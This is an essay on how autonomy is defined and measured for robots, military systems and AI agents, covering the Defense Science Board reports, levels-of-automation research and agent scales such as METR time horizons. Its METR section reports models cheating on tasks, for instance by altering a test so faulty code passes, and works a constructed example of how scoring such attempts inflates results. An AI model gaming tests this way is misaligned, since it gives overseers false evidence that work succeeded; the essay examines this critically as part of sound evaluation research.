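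A weaker air conditioner that removes a quarter of a degree a minute fails whenever the room starts above 25°C. If every starting temperature counts equally, its fulfilment is 55/60, or about 0.92. But most of those successes occur in rooms that were already cold. If the analyst counts only rooms that start between 20°C and 30°C, which need cooling, its fulfilment is 0.5.

The size of the behaviour potential is just as sensitive to how precisely one records the room's temperature. It is small if one records only whether the room is above or below the target. Recording to a tenth of a degree gives 601 possible starting points and at least as many paths. With exact temperatures there are infinitely many, so the analyst needs a rule for comparing the sizes of infinite sets. Goodrich and colleagues propose using probability measures but leave the demonstration to future work.

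Their other main example is a simulated robot on a 17-by-17 grid. It has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right through narrow passages in an irregular wall. At each step it chooses north, south, east or west, but moves in that direction only with probability $\rho$. It gains 2 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for moving into a wall. A discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards, and a standard algorithm calculates the best policy for the given values.

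The paper gives the probability of slipping in each of the three other directions as $\rho/3$. This must be a misprint, because the probabilities would then add up to $2\rho$, which is 1.8 when $\rho$ is 0.9. The correct figure is $(1-\rho)/3$, which matches the paper's statement that the robot goes in an unintended direction 60% of the time when $\rho$ is 0.4.

Goodrich and colleagues ran the robot 50 times in a hard setting and 50 times in an easy one:

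| Setting | $\rho$ | $\gamma$ | Time limit | Runs that reached the goal | Fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.4 | 0.9 | 40 steps | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.999 | 60 steps | 50 of 50 | 1 |

In the hard setting, the best policy kept the robot in the open area near its starting point. The goal is at least 32 moves away, so with a discount factor of 0.9, its reward of 2 is worth less than 0.08 at the start, while hitting a wall carries an immediate penalty of 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same reward is worth about 1.94, which is enough for the best policy to take the robot through the passages.

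A bolder policy would hardly have helped in the hard setting, though. Away from the walls, a robot that heads for the goal moves closer with probability 0.6 and further away with probability 0.4, so it gains an average of 0.2 squares per step and would cover about 8 of the 32 squares in 40 steps. In the easy setting, it gains an average of about 0.87 squares per step, or 52 squares in the 60 steps allowed.

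The slip probability, the discount factor and the time limit all differ between the two settings, so these two results can't show which mattered most. Goodrich and colleagues also tried other combinations and found that fulfilment rose when the robot had more time. It also depended on both the policy and the environment, so the same robot can be entirely self-sufficient in one place and helpless in another.

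### A better robot that doesn't rank higher

One might expect Goodrich and colleagues to rank robots by fulfilment, but they treat fulfilment as a measure of how much help a robot may need. For levels of autonomy, they use capability:

$$\text{level}(R_1) > \text{level}(R_2) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad SP(R_1) \supset SP(R_2)$$

The symbol $\supset$ means that the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right and something more. One robot ranks above another only if it succeeds in every case where the other does, and in at least one more.

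A robot can easily have lower fulfilment but a higher level than another. Suppose one delivery robot attempts 10 routes and completes them all, while a second attempts 1,000 and completes 600, including those 10. The second robot has lower fulfilment, 0.6 against 1, but a higher level. If it failed on just one of those 10 routes, neither robot would have a higher level than the other.

Goodrich and colleagues found a case of this in the grid world. They took three policies, designed for slip settings of $\rho$ = 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and ran each 50 times in a world where $\rho$ was 0.4, using the same random numbers for all three. The 0.9 policy succeeded in every run where the 0.7 policy did and in some others, so it had a higher level than the 0.7 policy. The 0.4 policy succeeded only twice, but one success was in a run where both other policies failed. Because of that run, the 0.9 policy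 did not have a higher level than the 0.4 policy, even though its fulfilment was much higher.

The counts are puzzling. In the 50 steps allowed, a robot should gain only about 10 of the 32 squares it needs, so success should have been very rare under every policy. The published description may omit some detail of the simulation. The argument about ranking doesn't depend on the counts, since one success outside the stronger robot's set is enough to prevent a ranking.

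This makes the rule awkward when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one robot succeeds 95% of the time, another succeeds 5% of the time, and their failures are independent. In each run, there is a 0.25% chance that only the weaker robot succeeds. The chance that this never happens is about 88% over 50 runs but only 8% over 1,000, so more testing makes the better robot less likely to rank higher. Goodrich and colleagues mention that defining success as reaching the goal with at least a chosen probability might solve this.

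Taken literally, the rule also has a problem when two vehicles reach D by different routes. The success potential is a set of paths, and these vehicles have no path in common, so neither set could contain the other. The grid world comparison avoids this by matching runs with the same random numbers, whatever path each robot took. Stating the rule in terms of the situations in which a robot succeeds would be clearer.

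The rule also separates level of autonomy from independence more sharply than ordinary usage does. A robot may succeed in more cases if a person helps it recognize objects, and Goodrich and colleagues then assign it a higher level of autonomy. Under a definition based on independence, the same help would lower its autonomy.

### Choosing the tasks, the weights and the permissions

A measure of either quality also depends on which jobs the evaluator includes. Suppose two hospital robots make deliveries along corridors and between floors, with these success rates:

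| Robot | Same floor | Between floors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 70% |

In a hospital where 90% of deliveries stay on one floor, A would succeed 87.5% of the time and B 79%. In a hospital where half go between floors, B would succeed 75% of the time and A only 57.5%. Both results would be accurate, but a manufacturer who could choose the test hospital could determine which one scored higher.

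Once the list of jobs is fixed, the weights raise the same problem, because someone has to decide how much each failure matters, and that can't be determined from the robot's behaviour. NIST's working group made its weights visible, so a buyer could dispute them. Goodrich and colleagues count every path equally in the grid world, but that is also a weighting, and it treats a late lunch as being as bad as a late delivery of blood.

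NIST's scale doesn't distinguish a lack of permission from a lack of ability. Two identical underwater vehicles could operate under different rules, with one free to replan and the other required to surface and get approval before it changes course. The second would be less independent of people on NIST's scale, even if the operator always agreed and the vehicle never needed her advice. Its score would be the same if it needed her help because it couldn't plan.

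Under the measure that Goodrich and colleagues propose, the result depends on whether the analyst counts the approval rule as part of the environment. If so, the restricted vehicle has a smaller success potential whenever the operator answers too late, and it appears less capable. If not, the two vehicles get the same score, even though the restricted one may spend hours at the surface waiting for approval.

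In response to a related worry, Goodrich and colleagues point out that a self-directed agent needs an algorithm for selecting its goals and actions, and that their measures apply to that algorithm too. This works for choices the machine makes itself. But an operator can withdraw permission without changing the machine's software, and no test of the algorithm alone could detect that. An evaluator would also have to read the machine's orders and check that they were still in force.

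## The objection that autonomy belongs to people and machines together

NIST's scale and the measures that Goodrich and colleagues proposed score a machine, even when part of the score depends on its operator. The Defense Science Board rejected that approach in its 2012 task force report. It argued that designers should judge people and machines as one system and advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy.

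The task force wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy. Its co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), listed their instructions in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*. The instructions included finding missed opportunities and reducing the cost of weapon systems and the number of people deployed forward.

### A definition in a report against definitions

In 2012 the Board defined autonomy as one or more capabilities that let a system carry out some action automatically or, within limits set by its program, in a "self-governing" way. This definition is much less demanding than the Board's 2016 one. A thermostat meets it because it makes cooling automatic. The Board traced the engineering use of the word to the fly-ball governor, which regulated steam engines.

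Elsewhere in the report, the Board wrote that autonomy is better understood as a capability that enables "the larger human-machine system" to accomplish a mission. It also wrote that, for its own purposes, any capability delegated to the machine counts as autonomous. The two statements are only loosely consistent. Under the second, if an aircraft lands itself, the landing is autonomous because someone delegated it, whether or not this helps the crew and aircraft finish the mission.

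Oddly, the report contains many attempts to define autonomy, even though it called defining autonomy a waste of time and money. The Board had seen the services, and even groups within a single service, pay to develop competing definitions and then reconcile them, though it didn't estimate the cost. It mainly objected that these definitions treated autonomy as a part that one could add to a vehicle. It also thought they encouraged commanders to fear uncontrolled machines, even though people supervise every autonomous system to some degree.

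The Pentagon adopted the Board's earlier definition for a while. In March 2015 the head of its autonomy research group presented it almost word for word in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), although the Board had already begun the study that would produce a different one.

### Why one vehicle can have several levels at once

The Board's case against levels starts from the fact that a vehicle does several things at once. Suppose a surveillance aircraft follows its route on its own, while its software marks possible trucks for an analyst to confirm and a crew member aims the camera by hand. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, navigation, truck-spotting and camera control are at three different levels, and an average would not describe any of them.

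The division of work also changes during a mission. If the pilot takes over for landing, navigation drops to the bottom of the scale while truck-spotting stays where it was. A label such as "level 6 aircraft" would be wrong for at least part of the flight.

The Board's other reason was that program managers had turned levels of autonomy into roadmaps, with each higher level as the next milestone. A manufacturer could reach the next level by adding functions to the vehicle, without building the displays that tell an operator whether it is still following the mission's priorities. The Board blamed this approach for brittle designs that needed extra staff to make up for what was missing.

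It didn't blame Sheridan, who in its view had wanted a way to describe how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment. He seems to have agreed, since Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying in 2018 that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He also considered the US road safety regulator's categories for automated cars a key example of levels that didn't suit their context.

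Bradshaw and colleagues endorsed the Board's reasoning in 2013 and added objections to levels of autonomy. One is that levels don't always form an order. A car that steers but can't brake is neither clearly above nor clearly below one that brakes but can't steer. Another is that levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent. A third is that levels describe how people and machines divide a job, but not how well they help each other do it. The endorsement wasn't entirely independent, since Woods, one of the four authors, had written a 2009 paper on responsible robotics with Murphy, the task force's co-chair.

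### Echelons, phases and trade-offs

The Board proposed replacing levels with three ways of looking at a system. The first is by "cognitive echelon", meaning the kind of decision and who makes it. An operator steers a vehicle and points its sensors, a team leader plans and replans the mission, and a commander allocates many vehicles among many targets. The Board thought designers had concentrated on the operator and neglected planning software for the team leader and commander.

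The second is by mission phase. Software might plan the route before take-off, watch during the flight for changes that make the plan obsolete, and sort the data and land the aircraft at the end. A designer would decide separately for each phase which tasks to give the machine.

The third is by trade-off. The Board listed five, each with a characteristic way of going wrong:

| What designers have to balance | Possible result of a poor balance |
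|---|---|
| best performance in expected conditions, and ability to adapt | brittleness |
| efficient use of a plan, and thorough checking of it | persistence with a wrong plan |
| centralized and distributed action | costly coordination |
| local and global views | too much data and slower decisions |
| short-term and long-term goals | breakdown in collaboration |

The underwater vehicle can illustrate the first. Its usual route, A–B–D, takes 5 units of energy, and the detour through C takes 6 in total. Suppose engineers can fit a 6-unit battery, or a 5-unit battery and a better camera that makes each successful trip worth 20% more. If a net blocks the leg from B to D, the vehicle with the smaller battery reaches B with 3 units, too few for the remaining 4-unit detour, and has to go home. If an abandoned trip is worth nothing and a net appears with probability $q$, the average values per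 trip are

$$V_5 = 1.2(1-q), \qquad V_6 = 1$$

The vehicle with the smaller battery does better if nets appear on fewer than one trip in six. It averages 1.08 if they appear on one trip in ten, but only 0.96 at one in five. Both vehicles have the same planner and the same orders, so a level of autonomy would not distinguish them.

The Board's own example was the growth in patrols by unmanned aircraft, which carried no crew but relied on many people elsewhere in the system. The military had expected to run about 20 patrols, but demand rose to 85, around the clock. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol, and if every patrol needed that many, 85 would take 14,450 people.

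The framework lists what designers should consider but doesn't include a method for deciding. The choice of battery depended on how common nets were and how valuable the photographs were, and an engineer would have to find those figures elsewhere. The Board called its framework a candidate for the Pentagon to refine, which seems fair.

### What changes when a machine takes over a task

Bradshaw and colleagues described autonomy as an idealized account of how a machine, its work and its situation interact, and agreed with the Board that it is not a component. A vehicle that works perfectly in one harbour may fail in another without any change to its parts.

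They therefore argued that "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer, because nothing can perform competently in every task and situation. Even a Navy SEAL, whom people usually think of as highly autonomous, depends on his team, and the team depends on the rest of the Navy. A machine is usually more limited still, since its designers fix its tasks and goals in advance.

This is true, but engineers can still use the word "autonomy" if they state the conditions under which it applies, as they must with SAE's driving levels. Bradshaw and colleagues' complaint applies best to people who leave them out.

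Bradshaw and colleagues also denied that full autonomy would remove a machine's need to work with people. NASA designed Remote Agent to operate without people because messages to a distant spacecraft take too long. The US Navy, by contrast, hoped that more capable machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews. Bradshaw and colleagues thought this overlooked how much of a crew's work is coordination. On a busy ship, a machine that works very well alone but can't coordinate with anyone may be a nuisance.

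A machine that takes over a task still leaves work for people. The owner of a household robot that cleans the floor must set goals, watch its progress and step in. According to the Board, growth in the data collected by the military's Predator drone required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The U.S. Air Force has listed related problems with automation, including heavier mental workload and decision aids that slow people down, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy.

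Even when automation makes work more efficient, people may not have less of it to do. Woods and Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems" holds that people will use any improvement to demand more work, or faster work. This is partly why Bradshaw and colleagues doubted that full autonomy is always desirable. But the law also implies that automation often lets an organization achieve more. A commander who wanted more patrols would be satisfied with an increase from 20 to 85, even though one who wanted a smaller staff would be disappointed.

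The Board's advice on small drones shows how hard it is to avoid thinking of machines as substitutes. Two soldiers often operated such a drone, one flying it and the other watching the video. The Board thought existing software could let one part-time operator run several drones instead. That may well have been possible, but by the Board's own reasoning the new operator would have a different job, and someone would have to check that one person could do it.

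### The defence of levels

Defenders of levels can assign one to each function rather than to the whole vehicle. Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* treats the level as one design choice, alongside which function to automate and when. The surveillance aircraft could then have a high level for navigation and a low one for its camera, and either could change during the flight. This largely answers the objection about simultaneous functions, but managers lose the single number that made levels attractive to them.

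The defenders also claim that levels of automation help predict human performance. David Kaber, who has tested levels in experiments with Endsley, defended them as a design tool but conceded that the evidence was inconsistent. His critics Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that he considered levels "handy" and the best guidance available, and wanted researchers to make them more detailed.

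The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, published in 2014 and covering 18 experiments. They tested the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall further. The hypothesis is that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails.

The study compared kinds of automation using four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In medicine, these could be flagging a symptom, diagnosing an illness, recommending a drug and infusing it. One system counted as more automated than another if it did more at the same stage or helped at a later one. A system that fully automates diagnosis can't be ranked against one that only suggests treatments, because the first does more and the second acts later. None of the 18 experiments required such a comparison, so the objection that levels don't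 always form an order didn't affect the results.

For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the versions by degree of automation and by result, treating results as tied if they didn't differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{PQ}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of versions that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $P$ is the number of pairs that aren't tied in the first ranking, and $Q$ is the number that aren't tied in the second. Suppose an experiment compares three versions, and the most automated one beats the other two, which tie. Then $C$ is 2, $D$ is 0, $P$ is 3 and $Q$ is 2, so tau is about 0.82. Tau is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and −1 when they are exact opposites.

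| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages are all in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts. The evidence is strongest for the first. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the situation awareness result narrowly met it. Results varied widely between experiments. In one by Endsley and Kaber, people reported a heavier workload and had better situation awareness with more automation, the opposite of both averages.

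The method also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In an experiment with only two versions, any significant improvement gives a tau of 1, whether the operators became 2% or 40% faster. The averages therefore show the usual direction of the effect, but a designer can't use them to estimate how much an extra level would improve or worsen performance.

Onnasch and colleagues found a sharper pattern in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped choose an action. The average tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They recommended that people who might have to take over stay involved in choosing actions. This advice is sensible, but the published values suggest that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 average rests on little evidence.

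A set of NASA slides presents the general finding as guidance and adds that designers can reduce the harm by making the automation transparent, which supports operators' situation awareness. This advice is close to what Bradshaw and colleagues wanted, and it weakens the charge that levels make designers ignore people. The experiments behind the guidance measured how people and automation performed together.

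### Students, pilots and nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the meta-analysis relied mostly on students doing laboratory tasks after brief training. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. In those four, tau for normal performance showed no pattern: it was −0.82 and 0 for two groups of military personnel, 0 for air traffic controllers and 1 for airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. More automation made no significant difference to the operators' normal performance or workload, and it was associated with better situation awareness.

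These results are a good reason not to apply the averages directly to a control room. They are weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect itself, which is mainly about breakdowns. Of the five experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers gave a result for taking over after a breakdown. That result was a tau of 0, which means the researchers found no significant difference, though there may still have been one.

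The critics also drew on evidence from practice. A US aviation working group found that several airlines had started with explicit levels of automation and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't form a simple hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a software architect who had reviewed two well-known scales asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody did. SAE still uses levels for cars, which is a counterexample, although Jamieson and Skraaning point out that its scale leaves out automatic emergency braking.

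Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied to Kaber's doubts by arguing that designers could simplify or elaborate the trade-off model to make it more useful. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated that if researchers elaborated it by adding separate scales for each stage, function and situation, they might end up describing every system individually and be unable to predict anything about the next one.

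Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full simulator. Their paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), did not find the trade-off, as the title indicates. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted that the degree of automation had made no difference in that study but denied that the study had properly tested the theory.

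Research on cars hasn't settled the matter either. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) say that mixed findings prompted their meta-analysis. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with a less suitable mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving.

Levels therefore have some value, especially for simple tasks, as a rough warning to check whether the operator could still take over when a machine chooses the action. The evidence gives much less support for treating the next level as a goal, because performance after breakdowns tends to get worse as automation increases.

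### What the Board kept in 2016

The Defense Science Board adopted much of this criticism in its 2016 definition. It used no levels, attributed autonomous function to a system rather than a component, and cited Bradshaw and colleagues in saying that no machine or person is truly autonomous. Its "Team" technologies included "observability and directability" in the near term and "mutual predictability" in the long term. An operator needs these qualities to see what a machine is doing, redirect it and anticipate its next move.

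The Board's view of teamwork remained more traditional in one respect, describing people and machines working together as "letting each do what it does best". Bradshaw and colleagues thought that assigning tasks by strengths was not enough, because each side also depends on the other. Planning software may compare 1,000 routes better than a person can, but the person can't sensibly approve its choice without knowing what it compared.

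The larger difference is in who has the autonomy. In 2016 the Board required a system to compose and select courses of action independently. It must have meant the machine, because if "system" included the crew, in line with the 2012 report, every remotely piloted aircraft would qualify on the strength of its pilot's planning, and the Board did not count such aircraft as autonomous. The 2016 definition brings people in through its sentence on delegation, which resembles the 2012 rule that a delegated capability counts as autonomous.

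Much of the 2012 criticism is compatible with defining autonomy as a property of the machine. When the underwater vehicle is out of radio contact and finds a route around a net, it does the planning, even though people supplied its map, goal and limits. An engineer who wants a better route needs to know whether to change the planner or retrain the crew, and a definition that assigns autonomy only to people and machine together would make it harder to tell which.

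But a vehicle that plans better on its own may do worse with a crew. Suppose one vehicle plans correctly on 95% of missions but reveals so little of its reasoning that its crew catches only one in ten of its mistakes. Another plans correctly on 90% of missions but displays its reasoning, and its crew catches six in ten. If the crews correct every mistake they catch, the first team succeeds on 95.5% of missions and the second on 96%, so a buyer who compared only the planners would choose the vehicle with the less successful team.

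## How autonomy is defined and measured for AI agents

A company choosing a coding agent has much the same problem as the buyer of the two vehicles, because its results will depend on both how well the agent plans and what its users notice. Researchers who define autonomy for AI agents have mostly concentrated on the user's role. The Defense Science Board's 2016 definition also covers AI agents, since it includes software, and it classifies a coding agent fairly clearly.

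### A coding agent under the 2016 definition

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice, and to fix it. The agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out the model's commands. The model writes a command, such as "search the payment code". The program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the model reports that it has finished.

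The developer has delegated the decision of how to fix the fault, and her settings limit what the agent may do. For example, it may edit the shop's code but not release the new version to customers. The agent therefore fits the Board's sentence on delegation, but only because of how she is using it. If the same model only suggested the next line while she typed, she would have delegated almost nothing.

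The agent also seems to be autonomous rather than automated. Its cycle of command and result never varies, but nobody prescribed its commands. By contrast, a program might always run the tests, have a language model summarize the failures and email the summary to the team. That program would be automated, even if it used the same model.

The agent clearly composes courses of action that nobody stored in advance. It might reproduce the double charge, discover that a slow reply from the bank triggers a second request, add a check for repeated payments and test that check.

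It is harder to tell whether the agent selects among courses of action. It could make the shop's server reject repeated payments, or it could disable the "pay" button after one click. A model might write out both options and compare them, or start on the first one it thinks of. Sometimes the agent proposes the options and the user selects one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent Claude Code and other uses of its models, found that the most common reason Claude stopped work was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. The Board required only that a system be able to select, so an agent that could choose but asks anyway still qualifies, while one that asks because it can't judge between the options may not.

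The agent's knowledge of the world is good where it can look things up, because it can read the code and run it. Its knowledge of the situation is less complete. If the team has agreed not to change the payment system before a holiday sale, the agent will know this only if someone has put it where the agent can read it. Its knowledge of itself is probably the weakest, because models often overestimate their chances of success, but the Board can hardly have required much self-knowledge for autonomy. On the whole, the agent is autonomous under the 2016 definition whenever someone gives it a real decision to make.

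### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. This is an independence definition that treats autonomy as a design choice. They argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing its model, tools or surroundings.

They illustrate this with one agent and one request, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022:

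| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports on request |
| 2 | collaborator | they agree on a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | consultant | the agent plans and does the work, asking the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | approver | the agent asks only when it is blocked or needs a decision confirmed |
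| 5 | observer | the agent produces the whole report, and the user can only watch or shut it down |

A very capable agent could be at level 1, for instance because the user wants to learn how to do the research, and a much weaker one could be at level 5 if its task were simple enough.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that often asks for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A developer worried about an agent's emails could reduce its agency by removing its email tool, or reduce its autonomy by making it ask before sending each email.

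The "user" can also be another AI agent. If one agent writes code and needs a second agent's approval for every change, the first agent has a low level of autonomy because its user is closely involved, even though no person is involved. The level describes the relationship between an agent and whoever gave it the task, so determining how much people supervise the pair requires assessing the two agents together.

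### One dimension among several

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four dimensions on which agents differ and define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The other three are goal complexity, generality and efficacy, which covers how far a system can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter.

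Their autonomy scale adapts SAE's levels of driving automation, despite SAE's advice against the word "autonomous". It runs from 0, where a system can act only as its principal dictates, to 5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. The principal is the person or group directing the system. They score four systems on all the dimensions:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
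|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, although one plays a board game and the other can operate a computer. AlphaGo chooses its moves without supervision, but people start and end its games and deal with technical problems.

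The ability that the Board considered central to autonomy falls mostly under goal complexity in this scheme. A system scores 3 or 4 for goal complexity if it can break a goal into subgoals and pursue them in a sensible order. A thermostat could score high for autonomy and very low for goal complexity, which avoids the argument about whether it is "really" autonomous. However, someone who reads only the autonomy score learns little about whether a system can plan.

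The autonomy levels still combine ability with supervision. At level 2, a system can do a range of tasks, and the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At level 3, it can do most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. It isn't clear where to put an agent that can do most tasks alone but whose principal insists on watching every step.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also reviewed seven definitions of AI agents from computer science. They found that autonomy appears in some form in all seven, but they found no standard way to classify or measure its degrees. One of the seven, from Shavit and colleagues, comes close to the Board's contrast between autonomy and prescriptive rules, because it requires that nobody specified the system's behaviour in advance.

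### Comparing the scales

There was still no standard in September 2026, when Lassiter and Bent compared several scales in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They sorted the scales by what they describe: the tasks an agent performs (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel), the user's role (Feng and colleagues), or the agent's role (an older scale from Morris and colleagues). The OECD has a four-level scale, from a system that only makes recommendations to one that acts entirely on its own. The upper three levels correspond to a human being in, on and out of the loop.

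The scales use some of the same words for different things. "Consultant" describes the AI's role at level 2 of the scale from Morris and colleagues, but the user's role at level 3 of the scale from Feng and colleagues. A "consultant-level agent" could therefore be one that responds only when asked or one that does nearly all the work.

Lassiter and Bent say that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by success. They don't say how many evaluations do this, and their example, the scale from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, isn't a benchmark. The claim is still plausible, because running an agent on 500 tasks is much easier than finding and watching 500 users. Lassiter and Bent agree with Feng and colleagues that capability benchmarks are not enough and that evaluators should also measure how much user involvement an agent requests.

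Lassiter and Bent's compendium does include a direct measure of independence, the human intervention rate, but lists it under safety. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad \text{interventions per step} = \frac{\sum_i H_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $h_i$ is 1 if anyone intervened in task $i$ and 0 otherwise, $H_i$ is the number of interventions, and $T_i$ is the number of steps. Suppose two agents each do ten tasks of 20 steps. The first needs one correction in every task, while the second needs 20 corrections in one task and none in the rest. The first has an intervention rate of 1 and the second has a rate of 0.1. But the first has 0.05 interventions per step and the second has 0.1, so the two versions rank the agents in opposite orders.

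*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, October 2026), a survey on machines that act on the physical world, defines autonomy as the degree to which people delegate action selection and adaptation to a system within a specified operating envelope. The survey warns against equating autonomy with the absence of human control. A robot might plan its own route, for example, but need authorization for a dangerous task when it arrives. The survey also separates autonomy from intelligence, since a narrow machine may run with little intervention while a sophisticated one works under close supervision.

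This definition is closer to the Board's whole position than the others are, because it requires both a choice of action and someone who delegates that choice. Under it, the thermostat would rate low because it has hardly anything to choose, and so would the surveillance aircraft whose crew leaves the planner off. Measuring autonomy in this sense would require listing the decisions in a job and checking who makes each one, but the best-known measures record something else.

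### Time horizons

The most widely cited measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$ is

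$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was nearly five hours.

A manager can't safely leave the model with five hours' worth of work, since it fails half the time on tasks of that length. If $\beta$ were 0.6, a model with a five-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about half an hour.

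METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person would take, so a model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes. METR gives the model no human help during a task, so it holds independence constant at a high level and measures how difficult a task can be before the model fails. The horizon therefore measures capability, even though people often cite it as evidence of growing autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly suggest comparing task lengths with human effort to gauge goal complexity rather than autonomy.

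The figure can vary widely with the scoring method. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. For a person, that ranges from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

A constructed example shows how scoring can make so much difference. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in eight, fails in six and cheats in six, perhaps by altering a test so that faulty code passes. If $\beta$ is again 0.6 and these attempts alone determine the curve, the results are:

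| Treatment of the six cheating attempts | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures | 40% | about 10 hours |
| leave them out | 57% | about 32 hours |
| count them as successes | 70% | about 82 hours |

The success rate less than doubles, but the horizon grows eightfold. When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the success rate greatly changes the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

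A buyer wants working code, so she should count cheating on a test as failure. The Physical Intelligence Team similarly notes that a robot hasn't closed a door merely by sending the command to its motors. But someone worried about misuse may also learn something from the cheating, because a model that finds a clever way to fool a test can compose a course of action, even if nobody authorized it.

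### Inspecting the code and adding help

Measuring independence requires a different kind of test. In 2025, Cihon and colleagues proposed scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it. For example, an inspector could look for an instruction that pauses the agent before it deletes a file, or for a limit on how many steps it may take. The inspector doesn't have to run the agent, so the method is inexpensive and the agent can't cause an accident during the test.

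Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it doesn't capture how users and agents interact. For example, the code may show that an agent asks for permission, but not whether anyone reads the request before clicking "yes".

They propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The agent attempts a set of tasks with a person or another AI available to help. In the first round the helper does nothing, and if the agent reaches a chosen success rate $T$, it gets level 5. Otherwise, the helper approves or rejects actions in the next round, gives advice in the one after that, and so on. The agent's level depends on the least involvement it needs from the helper to reach $T$.

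Suppose an agent succeeds on 55% of tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice. If $T$ is 50%, the agent is at level 5, but if $T$ is 80%, it is at level 3. A developer who wanted a low rating, perhaps to reassure a regulator, would prefer the higher threshold.

The more serious problem is that this test mixes capability back into the measure of autonomy. As on NIST's scale, a low score doesn't show whether an agent lacks permission or ability. A weak agent designed to run without any user involvement would fail the first round, and the helper could not help it in later ones. The agent is at level 5 under Feng and colleagues' definition, but the test might never assign it a level.

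The test would be more informative if evaluators reported both how often the agent asks for help under its normal settings and how well it does if nobody answers.

Feng and colleagues want such tests to support "autonomy certificates". An outside body would examine an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate, since the agent might then behave differently. The body would also need evidence that the agent stays within its certified level, which a test of how little help the agent needs doesn't directly provide.

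### What users allow in practice

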